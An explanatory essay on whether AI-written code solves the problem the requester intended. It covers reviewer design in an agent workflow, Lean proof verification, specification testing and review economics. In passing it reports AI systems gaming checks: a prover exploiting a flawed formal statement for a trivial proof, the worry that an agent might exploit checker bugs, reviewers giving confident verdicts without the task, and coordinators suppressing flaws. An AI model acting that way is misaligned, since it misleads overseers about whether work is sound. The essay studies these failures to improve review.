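The reviewer can also report that it can't verify a requirement from the diff. Suppose the specification for the memes site bars pages from showing other people's private memes, and the code that filters them is in a file the agent didn't change. The diff alone may not show whether the new pages use that filter. The reviewer lists the requirement, and the coordinator, which has the whole plan, must check it before marking the task complete. If the new pages don't use the filter, the task fails its specification review.

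The project designed this option before the merger, for the separate specification reviewer, which could otherwise only pass or fail a change. Without it, a reviewer unsure about a requirement had to search more of the code, reject work that might be sound, or let the work through.

### Nobody noticed the missing task description

Being able to say "can't verify" helps only if the reviewer realises that something is missing. The night after the merger test, Fable ran 25 further experiments on the workflow. In one, five reviewers received the prepared diff without the task description, and none of them noticed that it was missing.

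The reviewers gave confident verdicts on the specification anyway. They treated the plan's "global constraints" as the specification, though these were only rules for every task, such as which software versions to support and how to name things. A reviewer of the memes page in that position could report that the infinite scroll meets the specification because it uses the approved libraries and naming style, without ever having seen the word "paginate".

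Five runs are too few to give a precise rate. Reviewers might notice a missing description as often as half the time, but even that would be poor for something so basic. The runs also show that requiring a separate verdict on the specification doesn't ensure that anyone checks the work against it.

Version 6 tells the coordinator to give each reviewer the task description, the other agent's report, and the diff. The notes that Releasebot collects describe later bugs that could leave reviewers with the wrong material. Two plans with the same file name could share a folder, so that one plan's task description silently overwrote the other's. A formatting mistake in another plan turned a 177-line task into a 1,159-line description covering five tasks. In another case, an agent saved its work to the wrong branch (a separate line of development) and could then receive a clean review of an empty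 diff.

The developers fixed these problems in the scripts, which now keep the plans apart, reject a description that runs into later tasks, and reject an empty diff. This seems wiser than relying on the reviewer to notice them. A team with its own AI reviewer could similarly refuse to start a review unless the original request is attached.

### What the evaluations tested

Vincent's write-up of the merger experiment gives the saving but not the number of runs or how many planted defects each arrangement caught. The project's other tests give some idea of what the experiment measured.

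The revision plan that 董灵辛Dennis reproduces includes a test with a planted defect. An agent must write two functions that format reports, one for ordinary users and one for administrators, and the plan's sample code for the second repeats the layout code from the first. The repetition satisfies the specification but is poor workmanship, so the specification reviewer should approve it and the quality reviewer should object. The test fails if the repetition survives, or if only the final review of the whole project catches it.

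This test checks quality verification, so a reviewer could pass it every time and still be unable to recognise a wrong-problem error. It doesn't always test the reviewer, either, because a run also passes if the first agent avoids the repetition without help. The plan lists another test, "sdd-rejects-extra-features", which sounds closer to specification fidelity, but unrequested features are only one kind of wrong-problem error and probably not the hardest to spot.

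Fable recorded a prediction before each of its 25 experiments, which made them more disciplined than most informal testing, but they were small. The combination of changes it recommended for release passed two of three checks with planted defects, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Fable blamed the failure on variation between reviewers and an overly strict judge. Fable also reported that a set of five runs was still due before any of those changes shipped, and Vincent's announcement doesn't mention the outcome.

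Fable also designed the changes, ran the tests and interpreted the results. It found three mistakes in its own measurements, one of which had made a 41% cut in the length of reviewers' reports look like 74%. Fable deserves credit for catching them, but the results would be more reassuring if an outside team repeated the comparison.

If merging the reviewers made them slightly worse at catching errors, other improvements in version 6 could have hidden the decline. Version 6 banned coordinators from telling reviewers to ignore a particular problem or call it minor at most. Coordinators had done this in real sessions, and the flaw had shipped. Version 6 also changed how agents write plans. In testing, a plan in the new style needed one round of fixes, while the old style needed two to four.

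The saving of about 15% is easier to believe than the absence of any harm, because dropping a reviewer that reads the same diff a second time will save something. The result also fits the larger studies of AI judges, where asking about several criteria together was on average about as accurate as asking separately. But version 6's merged reviewer still gives two separate verdicts, and the instructions tell the coordinator to reject any review that lacks either one, so the result doesn't show that one overall verdict would be enough.

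The experiment also didn't test an intent reviewer that has information the quality reviewer lacks. Both original reviewers were AI models working from the written task and the diff, and neither could ask the user what they had meant.

### Inputs the specification never named

In September 2026, version 6.4.1 addressed a different weakness. In the project's evaluations, every agent that wrote the code had shipped the same crash, caused by an input that the specification implied but never named. For example, someone might type the address of page 900 on a memes site that has only 12 pages. Nobody would think to ask for a page that doesn't crash, so a reviewer who strictly compared the code with the request would find nothing wrong.

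The release changed both the plan and the review. Plans now list up to five inputs or failures that the specification implies but the planned tests don't cover, and the agent has to write a test for each. When the specification doesn't mention a behaviour, reviewers judge it by what a reasonable user would expect. Previously, they might have dismissed a crash as minor if the specification didn't cover it. Reviewers also list anything they declined to judge, and the coordinator decides what to do about each item.

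The crash is probably an ordinary fault, since the agents presumably planned to write code that worked. But asking what a reasonable user would expect takes the reviewer beyond specification fidelity and closer to intent. The reviewer might even catch the infinite scroll this way, because most people who ask for pagination expect to be able to go to the next page. The risk is more false alarms, since a reviewer can always imagine something else a user might want, and the release notes have no figures on how often that happened.

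The same release offered a cheaper mode in which one agent carries out the whole plan and a fresh reviewer examines everything once at the end, with no separate review after each task.

Meanwhile, the project moved some of its checking back to the start. Version 7, released in October 2026, brought back a separate reader for the design, but gave it a different job from the reviewer Vincent dropped in March. The new reader reads the design as if it had to build the product and lists the questions it would still need to ask. The agent answers what it can and asks the user the questions whose answers would change the product.

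Version 7 also asks users which technical choices they want to make themselves. The developers added this after a session in which the agent designed an iPhone app, never asked about the platform, and built a web app. If the written plan also called for a web app, two reviewers would have helped no more than one, because the code would have matched the plan.

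## What if the specification itself is wrong?

If a specification is wrong, work that follows it exactly will still pass a perfect check against it. Checking the work against the specification more carefully doesn't help, and it may do harm, because a clean result makes people more confident in the wrong product. Of the three checks a reviewer can make, only comparing the specification with the user's intent can catch this mistake. That check is also the hardest to automate, because the intent may exist only in the user's head.

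Mathematicians now face an extreme version of this problem. Software can check a proof against a written statement far more reliably than any reviewer can check code against a request. Most of the remaining risk is that the statement isn't the one people cared about, and somebody has to read the statement to find out.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a language for writing mathematics as code. An author writes a theorem's statement and then its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review.

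Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural Lean version is that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and looks like a proof of the intended theorem.

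The code can also prove a different theorem from the one in the headline. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and its Lean code together could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

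### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The proof, published on 20 November 2026, was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using four questions from the Xena post.

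| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

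The third question matters because code somewhere in 17 million lines could change the meaning of a familiar name. The separate copy of the statement relied only on Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's files could affect it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out cheating by adding an unproved assumption.

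The communities used several checkers because any one could have a bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner considered this a theoretical concern, but had just written con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. con-leche checked the Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on separate computers and later confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof.

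None of this software could answer the first question, so people had to, but they had very little to read. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain everything the release set out to prove, and the other 175,185 contain the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. In words, Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0, then s has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

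Artificial Wasteland removes each condition from a statement of the Riemann hypothesis to show what goes wrong. Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't ½.

When David Loeffler first announced a one-line formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, he left out the condition that s is not 1. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a filler value there. The omission was harmless because that value is about −0.977. If it had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been trivially false.

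Reading twenty lines is enough only if the names in them mean what they should. The definition of "riemannZeta" depends on other definitions in Mathlib, which depend on others in turn. People had good reason to trust these definitions because mathematicians had been using them before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that built them and also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers. If the definitions had been badly wrong, some known results would probably have been impossible to prove.

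The release also covered a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and the statements about them came from Alpöge's own files. Those statements had no such history, so Rubinstein's check includes an explanation of why they express what mathematicians mean.

Other proofs have weaker evidence that their statements are right. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This is better evidence than it sounds, because leaving a group out of the list would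 make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a proof would not expose an error that made the statement too easy to prove.

### Proving an easier problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems when he died in 1996, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version because he could not ask Erdős what he meant.

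In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key condition when writing the problem down. Without that condition, the problem followed from a known result, but nobody had noticed. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. An earlier paper contains a harder version, which Aristotle's proof didn't settle.

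The proof was valid and settled the problem as Erdős had written it, so a perfect fidelity check would have passed it. It took people who knew the subject and the earlier paper to notice that something was missing.

Two other Erdős problems had statements that were flawed in different ways. The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement. Problem 728 was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI-generated proof first settled one reading, though no one was sure it was the right one. Participants in the website's forum then agreed on what the problem should be, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended its argument to cover that version.

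*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, names these three kinds of mistake. A "translation" error is a bad formal version of a clear statement, as in problem 480. An "underspecified" problem leaves out detail the formal version needs, as in problem 728 or "could we paginate?" A "source" error is in the original text, as in problem 124. Comparing the formal statement with the original can expose a translation error, but someone has to decide what an underspecified problem means, and a faithful translation will preserve a source error.

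The maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, at least 83% of which were translation errors. Human experts review every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements still found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, which made them the only ones that could have produced a misleading success.

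Solving the wrong problem was far more common when an AI attempted open problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions that people marked as right or wrong, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Most of the others contained mathematical errors, but 50 were valid solutions to a reading that Erdős had not intended. Roughly four in five of the mathematically sound solutions therefore solved the wrong problem.

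That proportion is high partly because nobody had solved these problems before, and an AI that can't solve the intended version may still be able to solve an easier misreading. *LeanMarathon* presents a complete Lean proof as the way to close the gap between candidate solutions and meaningful ones. A Lean proof would expose the mathematical errors, but Lean's kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong reading.

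Mathematicians have found several ways to reduce the risk. The Formal Conjectures maintainers have AI provers try both to prove and to disprove the statements, because a surprisingly easy result often exposes a mistake. They also add simple test statements with known answers. For problem 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof but wrote the final statement by hand to prevent the AI from exploiting a mistake in it. Tao gives this account in a post that dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* summarises.

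Writing the statement before anyone has a proof helps too. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. A formal proof confirmed the counterexample against that version. A software team can get a similar benefit by writing its acceptance tests before the agent starts work.

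### Bugs outside the proof

Programmers can also prove that software meets a formal specification, but these proofs leave other gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that run across several computers. The systems' developers had proved important parts correct. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

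The study found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is a considerable success for formal verification. Most of the bugs it did find were where the verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. The proofs relied on assumptions about that code, some of which were false. A few bugs were in the specifications themselves or in the tools that checked the proofs.

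The memes page could fail in the same way. Suppose someone proves that the code for numbered pages never skips an item, assuming that the database always returns the memes in the same order. If two memes have the same date and swap places between requests, a visitor could see one twice and miss the other. The proof would still be valid, but the page would not do what the developer wanted.

### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

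Any software team can test its specification, even though few write proofs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that turning informal requests into checkable specifications is the main challenge in making AI-written code reliable. Because only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, Lahiri wants methods that find likely mistakes without taking much of the user's time.

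One method measures a specification's soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. An unsound specification therefore causes false alarms, and an incomplete one causes misses. The method needs some inputs with their correct outputs, and a sound specification accepts all of them. To measure completeness, a program alters each output and counts how many altered outputs the specification rejects.

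Lahiri gives the example of a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two rules:

- Every item in the output must appear in both lists.
- No item may appear in the output twice.

Take the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for which the correct output is [2, 3]. The specification accepts it, so it is sound on this test. Here is what happens with four wrong outputs:

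| Wrong output | What is wrong | GPT-4's specification | With a third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Leaves out 2 and 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Leaves out 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Repeats 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Includes 4, which is only in the second list | Rejects | Rejects |

The completeness score is two out of four. The specification never requires the output to include all the shared items, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Adding that requirement as a third rule raises the score to four out of four. Expert reviewers had labeled the original specification "strong", which suggests that a missing rule is easy to overlook when the listed rules are sensible.

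The score depends on somebody knowing which outputs are wrong. The three rules accept the output [3, 2], but whether they should depends on whether the user cares about order. Neither the request nor more tests will settle that.

### Asking about examples

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, puts such questions to the user. The AI model writes several candidate programs and some possible tests from the request. TiCoder looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail, because these probably show where the request is ambiguous. The user answers yes, no or undefined to each test, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answers.

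For the shared-elements request, TiCoder might first ask the user whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. After the user says yes, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder drops every program that keeps repeated items. The user can clarify the request this way without reading code or writing a specification.

In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, where a single input and output can reveal a misunderstanding, so the gain may be smaller on a whole application.

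Something similar could have worked on the memes page. If one candidate had numbered pages and another had infinite scroll, the system could ask whether a visitor should have to press "next" after the 20th meme. But if every candidate used infinite scroll, they would all give the same result on that test, and the system might never ask. Several drafts from one model could easily share a mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

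### Can an agent write the specification?

A team could instead have an agent turn the whole request into a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested this with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Agents had to specify which inputs were valid and which outputs were correct, in a form usable by Verus, a tool for proving programs correct. They could consult documentation and try their specifications on sample tests.

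The researchers then ran each specification on hidden tests, and a single wrong answer counted as failure. The tests included "hacks", tricky inputs that contestants had written to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, other leading models on 51.1–57.8%, and open models on 21.5–25.5%. The models, which all predate the current generation, often failed to specify problems that they could solve correctly in code.

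A simplified example in the paper shows the typical errors. The task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if it isn't there. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the right answer is 1, counting from 0.

- A specification that only requires the position to contain a 20 also accepts 3.
- One that doesn't require the input to be sorted accepts invalid lists.
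- One that requires each number to be larger than the last rejects this list, even though it is valid.
- One that makes no provision for −1 rejects the correct answer when the number is missing.

(Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" when it accepts nothing wrong and "complete" when it accepts everything right, which is the reverse of Lahiri's usage. It is safer to call a specification too strict or too loose.)

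An AI judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. This adds to the evidence that running a check is more reliable than having a model judge the work, though agents also make many mistakes when they write checks for a given requirement.

Contest problems are much clearer than most requests, since thousands of people have to compete on the same task. Nearly all of these errors are therefore errors in translating the problem into a specification. An agent writing a specification for a request like "could we paginate?" could make the same errors and also misread the request.

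### When the existing code is the reference

When a team uses newer technology to rebuild software that already does what people need, it can test the written specification against the old code. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) does this with three calls to a model. In the first, the model reads the code and writes questions with answers. In the second, it tries to answer the questions from the specification alone, and in the third, it compares the two sets of answers.

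In one example, the old code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000. If the specification leads the model to answer 20%, it contradicts the code and somebody should correct the threshold. If the specification omits the extra discount for premium customers, the model can't answer a question about it, so somebody should add the rule.

The researchers tried this on specifications for 15 programs in CardDemo, a demonstration credit-card system. A model revised the specifications seven times, using new questions each time, and the researchers scored the results on 911 questions not used in the revisions. The share of matching answers rose from 59% to 89%. Contradictions fell from 120 to 46, and missing answers from 256 to 59. When the model revised the specifications by rereading the code without questions, the share reached only 82%. More rounds probably wouldn't have helped, because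 the final revision fixed 21 answers and broke 21 others.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, revised the specifications and judged the answers, so any blind spot could affect every stage. Erata and colleagues therefore also had people review whether the questions and answers were correct and whether they covered behaviour worth keeping. For one of the two industrial systems they studied, they also compared the defects their method reported with an independent audit of the requirements.

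This method measures agreement with the code, which is useful only if the code does what people want. On the memes page, it would treat the missing page buttons as correct and change the specification to describe infinite scroll. Even in a rebuild, the old system may have bugs that its users want fixed. Erata and colleagues say that teams must record intended changes separately, which again requires someone to ask what people want.

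### Do agents ask, and does it help?

Agents seldom asked clarifying questions in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, even though unclear requests were the most common cause of misread intent in Tang and colleagues' data. Many turns need no question, but agents probably still miss many chances to ask a useful one.

Controlled tests support this. In *HumanEvalComm* (2025), Wu and Fard took short programming problems and made their descriptions ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The models responded with code rather than questions more than 60% of the time. Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] suggests why. A user could want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A model typically writes code for the first, more common reading, and the request can seem clear to anyone who has only that reading in mind.

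When a specification is vague, an agent can often do better by asking the user for clarification. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave agents a simulated user who had the full version. Interaction improved the agents' success rates by up to 74% over working from the vague issue alone. This gain is relative, so a 20% success rate would rise to about 35%. But the models were poor at telling vague issues from complete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to ask at the right time unless prompted.

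The experiment favoured asking questions. The simulated user always had the missing information, whereas a real one may not have thought about it. The simulated user also never got annoyed, as real developers sometimes do when an agent keeps asking for confirmation. A good question has an answer that would change the product, like the question about the "next" button.

Some people won't know what they want until they see the result. A developer who has never used infinite scroll might approve it when asked, then dislike it once it's on the page. Asking beforehand can prevent a lot of wasted work, but the requester still needs to try the finished page.

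## When is a separate intent review worth its cost?

Asking the requester a question, trying the finished page and reading the code all take time, so a review can catch more errors and still take more time than it saves. The value of a separate intent review depends mainly on how often the agent solves the wrong problem and how much harm the error does before somebody notices it. The extra review is probably a waste for a small change that the requester will look at anyway. It is easier to justify when the request is vague and a misreading would be hard to see or undo.

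### The break-even point

On average, adding an intent review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

The left side is the saving per output and the right side is the cost.

- p is the share of outputs with a wrong-problem error.
- d is the gain in detection, meaning the extra share of those errors that reviewers catch.
- L is the loss per miss, or how much more an error costs if it gets through than if a reviewer catches it.
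- c is the cost of the added review.
- f is the extra share of sound outputs that reviewers reject.
- F is the cost of sorting out one such false alarm.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them solve the wrong problem. Reviewers catch half of those and wrongly reject 5% of the sound work. Adding an intent review raises the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 15%. These figures are invented, though 15% is well below the false alarm rate of the stricter AI reviewers in the studies of finished code.

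The added review catches 10 more errors and rejects 95 more sound outputs, so only about one in ten of the extra rejections is correct. The reviewers still do better than chance, since rejecting another 105 outputs at random would have caught about three of the errors. Most of the extra rejections are false alarms because sound outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

If the added review takes six minutes per output and each false alarm takes half an hour to sort out, the team spends 100 hours on reviews and 47.5 hours on false alarms. It catches 10 errors for that, so the review pays only if each miss would have cost more than about 15 hours. The break-even loss changes a lot with the share of wrong-problem errors:

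| Share of wrong-problem errors | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms | Break-even loss per miss | Break-even loss if the review itself were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 99 | 75 hours | 25 hours |
| 5% | 10 | 95 | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 3.5 hours | 1 hour |

The last column roughly matches the situation of a team with a cheap AI reviewer. Even a free review can lose money if people have to deal with its mistakes.

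Real losses vary even more than those in the table. The developer who got infinite scroll complained one turn later, so a reviewer could have saved them a few minutes at most. If nobody notices that any user can delete any other user's data, the loss could be hundreds of hours plus the data. Agents also reduce the loss from some errors. When an agent can rebuild a page in ten minutes, catching the mistake early saves little time.

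A team can spend less time on false alarms by treating an objection as a question instead of a rejection. If the requester can answer each one in two minutes ("did you want page buttons?"), the 95 false alarms take about three hours instead of 47.5. The break-even loss at 5% then falls to about 10 hours, or about 20 minutes if the review takes no time. But the reviewer must be able to reach the requester, and a requester who gets nine or ten pointless questions for every useful one may stop reading them.

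### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only with errors the first one misses. Suppose one reviewer misses a fraction a of the errors in which the agent solved the wrong problem, and the other misses a fraction b. If their misses are independent, the fraction both miss is a × b. If some errors are hard for everyone to catch, that fraction is larger.

To work out how much larger, let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses an error and 0 when they catch it, and define Y in the same way for the second. The share that both miss is the average of X × Y. The covariance of X and Y is that average minus a × b. Their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives

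share both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

When both reviewers have the same miss rate m, this simplifies to m² + r × m(1 − m). If each misses 40% of errors, 16% get past both reviewers when they are independent, and 28% (0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24) when their correlation is 0.5. Out of 50 errors, one reviewer alone would miss 20, an independent pair 8, and the correlated pair 14. The correlation halves the number of extra errors the second reviewer catches, from 12 to 6. The 0.5 is invented, but Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391 on a language test.

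If each reviewer misses a share m of errors and their misses have correlation r, the second reviewer catches an extra (1 − r) × m(1 − m) of all errors. The same algebra applies to false alarms, so a correlation of 0.5 halves both the extra errors caught and the extra false alarms, compared with independent reviewers. The second review costs the same whatever the correlation, so a very similar reviewer is poor value for money.

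Two reviewers can also make each other less careful. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) describes a factory that adds a second inspection after the first. The first inspectors can relax because they know somebody will check after them. The second have little reason to look hard, because their findings could get the first team fired and they would get little blame for defects that both teams missed. The two inspections may therefore let through more than the one in a hundred defects expected if each caught 90%. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, if both reviewers relax until they each miss 52% of errors instead of 40%, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer. apenwarr offers no measurements of this effect, though some participants in the security experiment assumed that somebody else would handle security.

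### What the same effort would buy

A second review adds time as well as another opinion, and the time alone might explain the gain. Suppose a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a change misses 40% of wrong-problem errors. The team adds a ten-minute intent review, and misses fall to 28%, which means 6 more caught out of every 50 errors. But if the first reviewer would have missed only 30% when given 20 minutes, the longer review alone would have caught 5 more, and splitting the review would account for only one extra catch.

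A fair comparison therefore gives the combined review the same total effort. Suppose two reviewers have ten minutes each, and a reviewer who checks everything misses 40% of wrong-problem errors. If both check everything and their misses correlate at 0.5, together they miss 28%. If one checks intent and the other checks quality, only the intent reviewer is looking for wrong-problem errors, and must cut their miss rate from 40% to 28% to match the combined pair. If the combined pair's misses were independent, the intent reviewer would have to reach 16%. So splitting has the best chance of helping when two general reviewers would make much the same mistakes, since the second then adds little.

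Concentrating on one question can produce gains of that size. In the security experiment, telling people what to look for tripled the share who found at least one fault, and extra time probably didn't explain the increase. But those faults were visible in the code. An intent reviewer may need to talk to the requester, and if they then do better, the conversation may be the reason. A combined reviewer who had the same conversation might do just as well, so reviewers in both arrangements should get the same information too.

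What counts as "the same effort" also depends on what a team is short of. Two people who each review for ten minutes at the same time use 20 minutes of labour but finish in ten, while reviewing one after the other can add hours of waiting. For AI reviewers, it makes more sense to measure price and the human time spent on false alarms.

### How scarce is review time?

Companies that use coding agents already seem to be short of reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from the analytics platform Jellyfish to compare companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools. In the paper's August version, agents increased the amount of code but did not significantly increase, in the statistical sense, the amount of finished work. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's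 *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports newer figures from a November update.

| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
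| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the 12% that the August version ruled out, so the effect on finished work is still uncertain. The slowdown in review looks more certain. In the update, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. The economists estimate that companies put 43.4% more labour into reviewing and 22.7% less into coding. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers were catching the extra problems.

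Reviewers coped differently at a company with a much steeper rise in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their merged pull requests. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

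The share of pull requests that undid earlier work didn't rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of harm. It is especially likely to miss cases where the agent solved the wrong problem. A team that wanted page buttons but got infinite scroll might well add the buttons in a new pull request without undoing the scroll.

Other evidence is mixed on whether teams are skipping reviews. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI in which 31.3% more pull requests went through with no review as AI use increased. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of public repositories that merged every agent pull request unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily save time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) associates them with longer delays,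 although this may be because harder changes both attract AI reviewers and take longer.

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. However, a reviewer can see that code is meant to load memes as the visitor scrolls without knowing whether anyone asked for scrolling. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production. The rest would struggle to estimate how often errors get through or how much harm they do.

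When reviewers are busy, adding a few minutes to each review can delay the changes waiting behind it by much longer. In the simplest textbook queue, changes arrive at random, review times vary, and one reviewer takes the changes in turn. The average wait is then u / (1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the average review time. If an intent check then makes every review 10% longer, the reviewer is busy 88% of the time and the wait roughly doubles. If the reviewer started out busy only half the time, the wait would grow by about a third.

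### Ways to arrange the checks

Asking one reviewer for two verdicts adds almost no review time, so even a small gain in detection could justify it. Superpowers saved about 15% of its time and tokens by replacing two reviewers with one who gives both verdicts. Separate verdicts also show whether the agent should rebuild the page or just tidy the code. But one verdict may still influence the other through the halo effect, and the reviewer learns nothing new about what the requester wanted.

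Reviewing intent first, as a gate, avoids quality reviews of work the team will throw away, but this saves little time when error rates are low. If the gate stops 35 wrong outputs in every 1,000, the team avoids 35 quality reviews, or about 12 hours at 20 minutes each, but the other 965 outputs have to wait for the intent reviewer. Running both reviews at once wastes those 12 hours but avoids the wait, and the waste is trivial if an AI model checks quality. A gate is more useful when many outputs fail it, or when quality review is slow and expensive. Even then, a later fix to the code can change what the program does, so somebody may have to check intent again.

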